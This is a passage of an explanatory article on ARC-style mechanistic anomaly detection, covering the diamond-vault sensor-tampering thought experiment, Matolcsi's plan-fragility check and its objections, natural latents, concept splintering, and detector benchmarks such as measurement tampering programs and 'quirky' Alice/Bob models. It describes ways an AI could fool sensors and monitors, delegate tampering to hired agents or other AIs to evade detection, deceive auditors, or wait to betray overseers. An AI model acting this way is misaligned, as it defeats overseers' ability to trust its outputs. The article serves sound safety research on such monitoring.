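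Under the original rule, the monitor could leave the defense out of its explanation because the defense was rare in training, which caused the false alarm. Under the new rule it can't, because nothing else explains tonight's camera picture. When the explanation includes both the defense and the usual link from safety to agreement, the agreement follows. On the night of the tampering, the search can keep the two links to the individual sensors and drop the link to their agreement, so the agreement looks like a coincidence.

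### What the search still lacks

Nobody can run this search yet. It needs the definition of an explanation that ARC has been looking for since 2022. It also needs a meaning for "the covariance on one night", because covariance describes many nights together. One option is the product of the two sensors' deviations from the average, which is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 when both look good and (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.81 when neither does. Averaged over the trusted nights, these products give 0.09 again. But tonight's product is 0.01 whether the diamond is safe or a robber has fooled both sensors, so telling these cases apart requires dividing that 0.01 among its possible causes. ARC thinks cumulant propagation could do this in simple cases but doesn't know how far the method extends.

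The search could also go wrong by splitting links. Suppose the explanation distinguishes nights with the new defensive device from nights without it, and has a link from safety to agreement for each. Without the link for the rare nights, the explanation fits the trusted data almost as well, and the search can still explain each of tonight's readings, so it flags the honest defense. ARC hopes to rule out such splits, for instance by allowing only parts of one fixed explanation. But an explanation fixed in advance may omit a defense that nobody anticipated, and then no part of the explanation accounts for tonight's readings.

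The choice of sensors also matters. If two cameras look through the same window, the nearest common cause of their readings is the light coming through the glass, so a picture stuck to the window would pass as a safe diamond. The camera and the plate work better as a pair because they measure different properties, which a thief has to fake separately.

ARC called the approach plausible for simple explanations but said it was not sure whether it would work. ARC mostly set the approach aside until it knew more about how explanations behave.

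### Removing half of the plan

The other proposal comes from a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025). David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He left because he doubted its plans, and he warns that the posts may misrepresent some of those plans. The proposal starts from the observation that half-finished tampering tends to leave the sensors contradicting each other, while a half-finished attempt to protect the diamond may lose it, but then every sensor shows that it is gone.

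Suppose a thief will enter through the door or the air vent, whichever is open. An honest AI bolts the door and seals the vent, while a dishonest one lets the thief in, hangs a picture in front of the lens and puts a weight on the plate. The predictor then forecasts the readings for each plan with some of its actions left out.

| Actions kept | Honest plan: bolt the door, then seal the vent | Tampering plan: cover the lens, then load the plate |
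|---|---|---|
| Both | Camera yes, plate yes | Camera yes, plate yes |
| Only the first | Camera no, plate no | Camera yes, plate no: contradiction |
| Only the second | Camera no, plate no | Camera no, plate yes: contradiction |
| Neither | Camera no, plate no | Camera no, plate no |

The complete plans give identical readings, but only the tampering plan produces a contradiction. The check compares a plan with reduced versions of itself, not with past nights, so an honest plan doesn't set off an alarm, no matter how unusual it is. For this problem, that is a big advantage over asking whether the usual explanation still holds.

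ARC suggested a small test world for anomaly detection in general that would also suit this check. A robot pushes rocks of various colors and weights around a grid, while two cameras point at a diamond on a pressure plate. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The robot can trap the robber, or it can push diamond-colored objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight onto the plate. Leaving out the last push would reveal the second plan.

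### Objections to the fragility check

Matolcsi's main objection is that nobody knows how to carry out the check. If the AI wrote its plans in English, researchers could delete half the sentences and run the predictor again. But a very capable AI may produce plans in a form that people can't read, where it isn't clear what counts as an action. Matolcsi thinks that crude deletions, or adding noise to the AI's internal activity, might still expose some tampering, and strongly supports such experiments, but they don't require ARC's explanations. In principle, a good explanation would show which parts of a plan to remove, but as far as Matolcsi knew, nobody at ARC had worked out how to get this from one.

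A plan with n actions also has 2ⁿ subsets, more than a million for 20 actions and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this and expects some efficient search to work. Random sampling works in the simplest case, where a plan tampers with two sensors by one independent action each. A random half of the plan's actions includes exactly one of the two about half the time, so ten random tries all miss the contradiction with a probability of about one in a thousand. Plans with many necessary preparations are harder, because a random half nearly always omits something essential. Removing one action at a time handles those plans with only n tests, but it misses a plan that fools each sensor in two independent ways. An AI that knew about the check could choose such a plan, so the search would have to work even when the AI is trying to evade it.

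The problem is more serious if the AI hires people to tamper with both sensors, or builds another AI to do so. Without the AI's instruction nobody tampers, and with it both sensors are fooled, so neither case produces a contradiction. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC would respond by removing parts of the explanation rather than physical actions. The explanation should include "the hired people will cover the lens" and "the hired people will load the plate", and dropping either one would bring the contradiction back.

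But the explanation may not contain those steps. People often explain events by someone's goals, as when they expect food in a shop because competent employees have the job of stocking it. The explanation "the hired people want the sensors to look good, and they are competent" has no separate step for each sensor, and Matolcsi points out that it fits honest protection and tampering equally well. It is also unclear what deleting some facts would mean. An honest defense works partly because gravity stays constant, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the predicted picture would become contradictory without that fact.

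In discussing how to make sensors harder to fool, ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* had already argued that overseers can watch an AI's actions for signs that it is creating or instructing other agents. It also warned against giving up on a method too early because of such cases, since researchers can often handle them separately after solving the case without outside agents. ARC's reply to Matolcsi's posts in 2026 goes further, conceding that an AI that builds another AI will itself be unsure whether the new one is aligned, and that ARC can't guarantee that an aligned AI will solve this problem. ARC can only offer that AI the same alignment techniques that it offers people. This is a reasonable limit for ARC's research as a whole, but it means the fragility check still can't handle tampering that an AI delegates to another agent.

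The check can also raise false alarms. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and fake both sensor readings, while the AI guards the diamond, the camera and the plate. If the AI guarded only the camera, the robber would take the diamond, the camera would correctly show that it was gone, and the faked plate reading would show that it was still there. Because the sensors would contradict each other, the check flags an AI that did nothing wrong. Cleaning a dirty lens would also cause a false alarm, because without the cleaning the camera shows nothing while the plate still registers the diamond. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges the robber case as a weakness and has no solution. Matolcsi considers this problem somewhat serious, but less so than the lack of any method for carrying out the check.

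These false alarms are at least narrower than those of a novelty detector, since they come from plans that protect or repair the sensors. But a robber who knew about the check could attack the sensors to make the monitor block the AI's defense.

### Finding every unusual reason first

While Matolcsi was at ARC, its work on mechanistic anomaly detection looked for any unusual reason behind a good-looking outcome and left separating honest novelty from tampering for later. The fragility idea seemed to Matolcsi like a late addition with little connection to the rest of the research. Looking for anomalies first has some merit, since people could review the alarms and add whatever proves harmless to the trusted data, as Xu suggested.

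The order works only if the detector's output shows which step was unusual. A single suspicion score can be equally high for a strange defense and a strange picture, and no later processing of that score can tell them apart. Researchers also disagree about how many alarms would need sorting. Matolcsi expects constant false alarms, even from a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expect them only in more outlandish situations. Without a working algorithm, Matolcsi isn't sure the disagreement even has a definite meaning.

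### Imitating a trusted model

ARC often studies an easier problem in which a trusted model, T, determines what counts as an anomaly. T is reliable but very slow. A second model, U, learns to give the same answers quickly, but might act against its overseers once it is in use. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would give. A new drill causes no confusion under this definition, as long as T would correctly answer that the diamond is safe. The remaining task is to detect a difference without running T, in about the time it takes to run U.

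Matolcsi is pessimistic about this too. Let T be a program that works through every possible continuation of a chess game, and U a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but a given part of T's enormous search may have no counterpart in U. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how to explain their agreement well enough to notice when U plays badly on purpose. The explanation is even harder if T can look things up on the internet or consult people, because it must also cover how those sources behave.

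If a fast imitation of a trusted model is available, there is a good case for using the imitation's answers and skipping anomaly detection. Let M be the capable model and m the imitation. A monitor could run both and accept M's answer only when the two models' answers are close. Using m alone takes less compute, since only one model runs, and it always gives an answer, while the monitor rejects some cases. The monitor, however, can provide M's better answers when it accepts them.

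Suppose the monitor accepts differences of up to 0.1. On an ordinary night, M's probability that the diamond is safe is 0.97 and m's is 0.92, so the monitor accepts M's figure. On the night of a new defense, M's estimate is 0.98, but m doesn't model the device and its estimate is 0.60. The monitor raises a false alarm, though using m alone instead would have given the overseer a poor estimate. Imitation therefore does not remove the difficulty with honest novelty, because it works only as far as the imitation can model what is happening, and it often can't in the cases that matter here.

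Anomaly detection might tolerate large differences between M's answer and m's, as long as M reaches its answer by a familiar immediate route. If so, it would let through good answers that m could not have produced. But nobody has a method for judging the route, so imitation is currently more practical.

### ARC's work since 2025

ARC does not seem to have developed either proposal much further in 2025 or 2026. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, lists four recent publications on ARC's line of work, and none of their titles concerns either proposal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient of ARC's plan. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher says the method's false positives are among the objections that worry them most, and describes the method as a test case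 for explanations that ARC may still revise.

Christiano still wants to define the diamond's presence as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations, which is the intuition behind the common-cause proposal. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he calls this the most philosophically tangled part of the plan and says his ideas about it are "far from a complete story".

He also describes a way to use explanations that might avoid the question of novelty for a while. One would estimate the chance that an investigation of tonight's events would find something horribly wrong, rather than ask whether the events are unusual. A theft should raise this estimate even if the cameras look fine, and a new defense should not raise it if the diamond is really there. The estimate fails when the AI could mislead the investigators too. One could then ask what they would find if they first shut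 down every AI. Christiano thinks answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants but would not be bulletproof, and that at some point one has to refer to the causes of the observations.

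## Whether the line can be drawn without knowing what people care about

ARC tries to detect breakdowns by examining how a situation came about. Sceptics doubt that this is enough. They argue that any new situation resembles earlier ones in some respects and differs in others, and that only someone who knows what people want from a concept can tell which differences matter. If they are right, training a reporter only on neutral questions such as "is the diamond there?" leaves out information needed for the hard cases.

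### Nanobots and a different drill

In Matolcsi's main example, a robber builds a swarm of nanobots that seize the diamond, a kind of theft that never occurred in training. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the nanobots carrying the diamond, which falls back into place before it has left the vault. The cameras correctly show it there. The question is whether it stayed "for the usual reason."

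That depends on how one describes the usual reason. According to ARC, the picture stays the same on an ordinary night because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. This is also true on the nanobot night, since the stone stays intact. But ARC gives a stricter reason when it explains why a perfect replica would fail the test. The atoms normally stay where they are because small disturbances are too weak to dislodge them, whereas a theft is a huge disturbance. Lifting the stone and dropping it is also a huge disturbance, so the AI's honest defense fails the test too if we use the stricter reason. ARC suggests that one could define "not stealing the diamond" as any action that leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, but with the stricter reason, this definition would count the AI's defense as a theft.

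Matolcsi doubts that any boundary would group the nanobots with ordinary nights while leaving tampering on the other side. He and his former colleagues also disagree about whether a slightly different drill would set off the alarm, but both sides could be right about different explanations. An explanation that includes how the door's steel resists a rotating bit doesn't cover a drill that cuts with heat, while one that includes only the fact that the door holds until the AI responds covers both drills. It isn't known which kind of explanation an algorithm would find.

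Filan pointed out to Xu that if we insist on broad explanations, a broad enough one also excuses an AI that was waiting all along to betray its overseers. Matolcsi adds that such an AI may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in training, in which case the betrayal wouldn't be entirely new.

| Description of the usual reason | New drill | Nanobot defense | The AI steals the diamond and fakes the picture |
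|---|---|---|---|
| The door resists steel bits. | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| The diamond stays in the vault and the cameras record it. | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| The AI does what serves its long-term goal. | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The overseer wants the middle description. All three may be true of every training case, and a sceptic will say the middle one stands out only to someone who already knows what the vault is for. Matolcsi allows that a suitable line might exist, but says he never understood why ARC expects one. His examples don't prove that no such line exists. ARC is trying to find the middle description without asking anyone about values, by searching for a common cause of several sensor readings.

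### The mirror-imaged dog

A second example comes from the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*. The article considers algorithms that learn a concept from easy cases, which people can label, and extend it to cases people can't judge, without ever giving a false "yes".

Suppose a surgical robot could turn someone's pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life on Earth mostly uses only one of the two. The mirrored dog would have working organs but would starve, because it couldn't use any food on the planet. An owner who had never heard of handed molecules would call the dog healthy after the operation, and even an autopsy would turn up nothing wrong. Carrying the dog across the room or turning it around is also a simple geometric operation but does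 no harm, and geometry alone doesn't show that mirroring is the dangerous one. A general rule against mirroring would be too strict, since nobody minds if a diamond is mirrored, and it wouldn't help with the next example of this kind.

The article argues that the training data contain only objective questions, so if the algorithm extends "healthy" correctly to such cases, its information about what people value in a dog must have come from somewhere else. If the algorithm could always settle at least one new case, one could add that case to the training data and repeat until it had settled every case, including those where people would need their values to decide how to revise the concept. That seems absurd, so such an algorithm probably can't exist.

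The author concedes that this isn't a proof, and commenters found gaps in it. Suppose each improvement to a text classifier lets it ignore one more blank space at the end of a text. The classifier will keep settling new cases forever without settling a text that is hard for some other reason. Repetition also can't add information that the original labels lacked. And if each round has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance that 100 rounds introduce none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

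One commenter preferred a simpler argument. Two worlds could have the same labels for all the easy cases but different right answers for some new case. An algorithm that must never output a false "yes" can't output "yes" for that case in either world. The author replied that this argument would also rule out ordinary learning. A set of labelled cats and dogs never excludes the possibility that the labels meant something else, but classifiers still learn to tell cats from dogs.

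A more practical reply is that the concept doesn't have to cover every case. If someone takes the diamond apart and reassembles it molecule by molecule, the reporter can answer "ambiguous", and the AI can stick to plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. The overseer then doesn't have to decide the hard cases, but the reporter still has to identify them. For example, it needs some basis for answering "ambiguous" for the mirrored dog and "yes" for the dog facing the other way.

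Much of that reason is ordinary science. A good predictor would forecast that the mirrored dog will starve and that the mirrored diamond will be fine, so the two cases differ in their chemistry even if their geometry is alike. But the mirrored dog's heart is also on the other side of its chest. Both the starvation and the moved heart break a regularity that held for practically every earlier dog, and only the starvation matters to the owner. So the example shows that some information about values is necessary, though perhaps not much. Here it would be enough to know that a healthy dog has to be able to eat.

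### Is a cat a new class or an unusual animal?

Yang and colleagues ran into the problem when they built ImageNet-OOD, even though judging novelty by labels fixes the list of known classes in advance. A classifier that has learned to separate dogs from vehicles could equally be described as separating animals from vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class under the first description but is an unusual member of a known class under the second. Yang and colleagues compare the second case to a dataset in which one subgroup, here dogs, happens to dominate its class.

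To exclude such cases, they used WordNet to find categories that contained two known classes, widened each class to the level just below such a category, and rejected any candidate that fell inside a widened class. This makes the test cleaner, but a monitor in use can't reject the inputs it gets.

Whether a photograph of a cat should set off an alarm depends on what the classifier is for. A car that brakes for animals should treat the cat as one more animal. A clinic that uses the same classifier to choose flea treatments needs the alarm, even if the photograph is identical, because some products for dogs are poisonous to cats.

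Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. A benchmark based on labels may count an "African bush elephant" as new because the known class is "African elephant". They propose measuring how new an image is instead of arguing about whether it counts as new.

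Their measure uses CLIP, which turns both pictures and texts into lists of numbers. They learned a way to rearrange these numbers so that one half reflects the subject and the other half the style. They trained it on short texts, aiming for a change in the object's name to affect mainly the first half and a change in a phrase about style or image quality to affect mainly the second. They then measured how far each test image was from the nearest ImageNet-1K image in each half, and sorted the test images into eight levels of each kind of shift, giving 64 groups.

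For most detectors, AUROC was almost 0.40 higher at the largest shift in subject than at the smallest. MSP's AUROC rose by about 0.056 with each level of subject shift and fell by about 0.020 with each level of style shift. The photographs in this test varied little in style, which may explain why the results differ from those of ImageNet-OOD, where detectors responded more strongly to style. When Long and colleagues generated images in stronger styles, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors began to flag them as novel because of their style.

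A scale is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but someone still has to decide what level should raise an alarm. The researchers had also already used their own judgment to choose which phrases described a subject and which described a style. An art dealer, for example, would not treat the difference between a painting and a photograph as one of style.

### A new breed that detectors could not find

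In a second study, the same group showed how the choice of labels limits what a detector can notice. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, take the average feature vector μ of each known class and define the *semantic space* as every direction that one can build from the differences between these averages:

S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, …, μ_{k−1} − μ_k).

All remaining directions form the *covariate space*. For a simple linear classifier, under idealized assumptions about the data, training provably makes the classifier ignore this space. If a new class differs from a known one only in those directions, the classifier's outputs for the two have the same distribution, and no detector that relies on these outputs can tell them apart.

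Suppose there are four classes that differ only in the first two coordinates, with averages at (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). A new class at (1, 1, −1, −1) matches the first class in those two coordinates and differs from it only in the other two. In the researchers' version of this experiment, MSP had an AUROC of 0.51 for such a class. The AUROC was 0.79 for a new class at (0, 1, 1, 1), which is much closer to the first class but differs from it in the first coordinate.

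They then repeated the test with photographs of dogs. One network learned 100 breeds as 100 classes. Another learned the same 100 breeds as a single class, "dog", along with 99 other kinds of object. Both had to distinguish 26 new breeds from the 100 familiar ones. With the first network, nine of the ten detectors scored above 0.70. With the second, all ten scored between 0.48 and 0.52, although most scored around 0.80 at finding new kinds of object. In a later version of the study, five methods that change the training itself also scored only 0.50 to 0.53 on the new breeds.

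Not flagging a beagle is a failure only for someone who cares about breeds. If the user wanted to know whether the picture shows a dog, the beagle is harmless novelty, and the detector is right not to flag it. The labels therefore reflect what people care about before anyone has chosen a detector.

Real networks don't follow the theory exactly. In the later version, detectors scored between 0.77 and 0.86 at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones, even though corruption doesn't distinguish any of the known classes from each other. Training had left the networks sensitive to differences that the labels didn't require them to learn. So labels can cause a detector to miss differences that matter and still not stop it from raising false alarms about irrelevant ones.

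### When a concept has several successors

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features that mark a concept stop occurring together. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a continuum. At one end is a car in a new color, which is obviously still a car. At the other end, the model's basic categories change, and it may be unclear what the old concept refers to.

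Sometimes the old concept has one clear successor. Armstrong's examples come from physics, where relativity changed the meaning of mass but left little choice about what should replace the old idea. But temperature has at least two successors. One is the quantity physicists define as the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and the other is how hot or cold something feels. Armstrong cautions that physics may make the problem look easier than it is, because rival successors may have disappeared over time.

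Armstrong makes this exact by comparing an old model with a more detailed one and asking how to carry the concept over. The concept has splintered if several natural ways of carrying it over agree on all the old cases but differ on the new ones. In one of his examples, an AI gets rewards for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them, and none for pictures of unsmiling people with the word "sad". It then learns to change the text. A picture of a frowning person marked "happy" forces a choice between the expression and the caption. Armstrong and his colleagues at Aligned AI have published a benchmark in which a system has to detect the split and propose a candidate for each reading. The enumeration algorithm from *Knows What It Knows* is similar in that it stops when the surviving rules give different answers.

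It's less clear how many candidate features there are. Armstrong describes pictures that show one digit above another, where a picture of two zeros is labeled "zero" and a picture of two ones is labeled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any single curve of either digit would also predict the label. Further pictures without labels can narrow down the candidates. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits, but if they show digits whose left and right halves don't match, a different distinction is useful.

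Data can show which features no longer occur together without anyone consulting human values. Deciding which of those features a concept should follow is a separate question, and Armstrong says that even counting just two candidates in the "happy" example reflects a human judgment about which features are important. The candidates also have to be limited. Otherwise, "red, except for this object" would be as good a successor to "red" as any other, and every new red object would split the concept. Armstrong's definition excludes such candidates by requiring the successor to be natural, but he has no exact measure of naturalness.

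### Natural latents

The best reply to the sceptics is that many concepts follow structure already in the world, so different minds will find them whatever they care about. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell set out to prove when one mind's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another's.

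Suppose that Alice and Bob both predict two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination. They may explain these observations with completely different hidden variables, or *latents*. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
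- *Redundancy*: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Either observation is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. One can measure it in any sizable portion of the gas, and once it is known, the motion of the molecules in one portion provides almost no further information about a portion some distance away.

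If Alice's latent Λ is natural, then Bob's latent determines it, provided that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. Either observation, X₁ or X₂, is enough to work out Λ, so Λ is information that the two observations share, and Bob's latent must contain all the information they share. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because both satisfy mediation trivially. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

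The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. If each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ, and Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Λ. In the paper's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same again. The second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

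### What this guarantees for the vault and the dog

Let X₁ and X₂ be two separate parts of the diamond. Each part shows where the diamond is, and once that location is known, the tiny vibrations of one part reveal almost nothing about the other. The diamond's location is therefore approximately a natural latent. This is true whether a lock, a new response to a drill or a swarm of nanobots kept the diamond there. A predictor that accounts for how the parts move together must represent the location in some form, and that representation still has the value "in the vault" after the nanobots have fallen. This is a good answer to Matolcsi's example. It replaces the question of whether the explanation is the same with whether the latent has the same value, and it needs almost no information about what people care about.

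But the answer depends on using parts of the stone as the observations, and an overseer usually has only sensor readings. Let X₁ be the camera reading and X₂ the pressure plate reading, and suppose both were right on every trusted night. Then "the diamond is safe" is a natural latent, but so is "both sensors show a diamond", since the two had the same value on all those nights. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other, so it gives no reason to prefer the direct translator over the human simulator. On a night when a thief fools both sensors, only the second latent is still natural, because neither reading reveals the theft.

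Allowing for small errors makes this worse. Suppose again that the diamond is safe on 90% of nights and that a thief fools both sensors on one night in 10,000. Without any information about tonight, the uncertainty about whether the diamond is safe is about 0.47 bits. The sensor readings alone reduce it to about 0.0015 bits, averaged over all nights. By this measure, a concept that is wrong on every night of tampering counts as an almost perfect translation.

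The theorem falls short of a working monitor in other ways. People and a capable AI often won't agree on the probabilities, since most people have no opinion about what nanobots would do. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Bob's latent may determine Alice's only through a very complicated function, so a translation can exist that no one is able to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to work out which words correspond to which latents.

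The atomic copy shows that naturalness can also conflict with what people care about. Suppose the original stone is in the vault at nine o'clock and has been swapped for the copy by ten. Examining either stone reveals what kind it is, so "a diamond of exactly this kind is in the vault" carries over. No examination of the stone at ten reveals whether it is the original, so "this particular diamond is in the vault" fails the redundancy condition. That result suits someone who wants the stone for an industrial drill, but not someone who inherited it from a grandmother. Under ARC's test for the usual reason, the result is the opposite, and the copy counts as a theft.

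The dog has too many natural latents. Each part of its body shows roughly where the dog is and, once mirrored dogs exist, the handedness of its molecules. Both latents are about equally natural, and the two conditions don't indicate that only handedness affects the dog's health. The theorem helps even less before the operation, because no dog has ever had molecules of the other kind. There is then no uncertainty about handedness, so a model that leaves it out meets every condition.

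A monitor might still catch the problem by comparing an examination of the dog's organs with a forecast of its weight a month later. The two used to lead to the same conclusion about a dog's health, but for the mirrored dog they don't. Detecting this mismatch doesn't require knowing what people care about, but someone had to include the dog's weight in the comparison rather than, say, the side its heart is on.

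Armstrong uses temperature to show that a concept can have two successors, and Wentworth and Lorell use it as their standard example of a natural latent. Both uses are correct. The physical quantity will turn up in any model that explains why measurements from different parts of a gas agree, but how hot a room feels also depends on humidity, moving air and the person in it. An engineer who asks an AI to keep a tank of gas at a steady temperature wants the natural latent. A nurse who asks it to keep a patient from getting too hot may want the other successor, how hot the room feels, and the AI could not learn that from the gas in the room.

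## What experiments with mechanism-based detectors show

Nobody has an algorithm that finds the reasons, in ARC's sense, behind a large model's output, so experimenters have tested simpler substitutes. Most of these compare a model's internal activity on a new case with its activity on trusted cases. If an experiment's harmless cases all resemble the trusted ones, a detector that flags everything new can get a perfect score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector can recognize harmless novelty.

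AUROC can hide the problem even when the harmless cases are new. Suppose trusted cases score between 1 and 2, honest new cases between 5 and 6, and breakdowns between 8 and 9. Every breakdown scores higher than every harmless case, so the AUROC is 1. But a user who has only trusted cases will put the threshold near 2, and the detector will flag every honest new case. A threshold of 7 would separate the breakdowns from the harmless cases, but the user has no way to find it. None of the experiments below reports what share of honest new cases a detector flags at a threshold fixed in advance.

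### Tampering in short programs

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets. One turns ARC's vault into Python code. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond, then runs a few actions by a protector and a robber. Three measurements then record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example without tampering, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes the glass. In one example with tampering, the robber takes the diamond, but the protector has added an equally hard rock and rewritten the code behind the other two measurements, so all three still look good.

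This early benchmark did include honest novelty. Its trusted programs use only 29 simple kinds of action, which never lead to tampering, while its untrusted programs also use 76 harder kinds. An honest success among the untrusted programs may therefore involve actions that never occur in the trusted set, and a detector should still pass it.

Two of the detection methods that bear directly on the problem use a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The first probe learns to recognize cases where the measurements contradict each other, then is used to check for the same signs in cases where they all agree. This resembles the idea of removing half of a plan, except that the contradictions come from tampering that failed on its own. The second probe learns to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the assumption that tampering will look stranger than real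 success.

Four methods, including these two, beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. In another collection, an AI in a story has to make a profit but may deceive its auditors instead. Some of the AIs that do make a profit use hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering. The contradiction probe did best there but was far from perfect. On a third task, judging whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no method beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues note that this collection has no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence.

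The second probe's success suggests that tampering in the vault programs looked stranger than honest novelty, which may not be true elsewhere. Roger and colleagues also left out of the evaluation any honest case in which a measurement would have looked good even without the diamond, such as when someone adds a hard rock and the diamond stays put. These cases made up half of the generated data. They were excluded because a detector that flags them still removes the incentive to tamper. But they are the programs' equivalent of cleaning the camera lens, where a selective detector would be most useful.

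The benchmark seems to have had little follow-up. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner wrote that better methods probably existed but that Redwood had no concrete plans to continue the work.

### Alice, Bob and harder questions

Most later experiments use "quirky" language models, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI introduced in December 2023. These models learn to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a flawed rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule raises the first digit of every sum by one, so 12 + 14 = 36. The detector receives trusted Alice cases and has to flag when the model uses Bob's rule.

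The first detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95, even though the test questions were harder than the trusted ones. However, every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could do well by reacting to an unfamiliar name. Such a detector might also flag a harmless prompt that contained a new name.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 names for each character. The trusted cases used the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter and the twelve other names for each character. A harmless test case is a hard question with a new name and an honest answer. This novelty is mild because the topic, the format and the right way to answer stay the same.

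They fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried several kinds of internal features:

- *Activations* are the values that the model computes at a given layer.
- *Attribution* estimates how much the choice between "yes" and "no" would change if one replaced a part's output, for example with its average.
- *Probe shift* estimates how much such a replacement would disturb a probe that predicts the model's answer.
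- *Sparse autoencoder features* re-express the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

They scored these features mainly with Mahalanobis distance and the *local outlier factor*, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbors are. If a new case lies 6 units from the nearest trusted cases, which lie 2 units from each other, its factor is roughly 3. For the sparse features, they also counted how many were active on the new case but on no trusted case.

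The table gives the AUROC of the detectors that had only trusted cases to learn from.

| Task | Which models learned Bob's rule | Mistral: average detector | Mistral: best | Llama: average detector | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | Both | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | Mistral | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Mistral | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
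| Science questions | Mistral | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | Both | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Addition | Both | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | Both | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | Both | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | Llama | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | Both | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Averaged over tasks, the best combination of features and scoring rule reached 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test cases as a group reached 0.94 and 0.79. The "best" columns overstate the performance a user could expect, since the user wouldn't know in advance which detector suits a task.

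Detection scores for Llama were low on three tasks because it never properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. The detectors did fail on city populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned Bob's rule but even the best detectors scored only 0.58 and 0.74.

On modular addition, by contrast, Mistral had not learned to answer differently for Bob, yet the best detector separated the two characters almost perfectly. The detector was probably reacting to the names rather than to a different way of answering, which would give users repeated false alarms.

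Bob's rule also gives the right answer some of the time. For example, both Alice and Bob say no when asked whether 12 + 14 = 50. The best detector for Mistral scored 0.93 on questions where the two characters agree and 0.96 on questions where they disagree. Alarms on the questions where they agree are useful to someone who wants to know whether the usual explanation holds, though someone who cares only about errors would call them false.

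Two tasks accidentally included a stronger kind of novelty. For city populations, the right answer was "true" for all the easy Alice questions and for none of the hard ones. The answers to the science questions also flipped almost completely. On Mistral, the best detector still reached 0.99 on populations but only 0.64 on science, so a change in the usual answer doesn't always make a detector fail.

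These figures measure how well detectors rank hard Bob questions above hard Alice questions, not whether hard Alice questions would stay below a threshold set on easy ones. EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on the population task suggest that many might not. One direction separated Alice from Bob, and another separated easy Alice questions from hard ones. A detector that measures overall distance from the trusted cases combines the differences along both directions.

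### What the detectors were measuring

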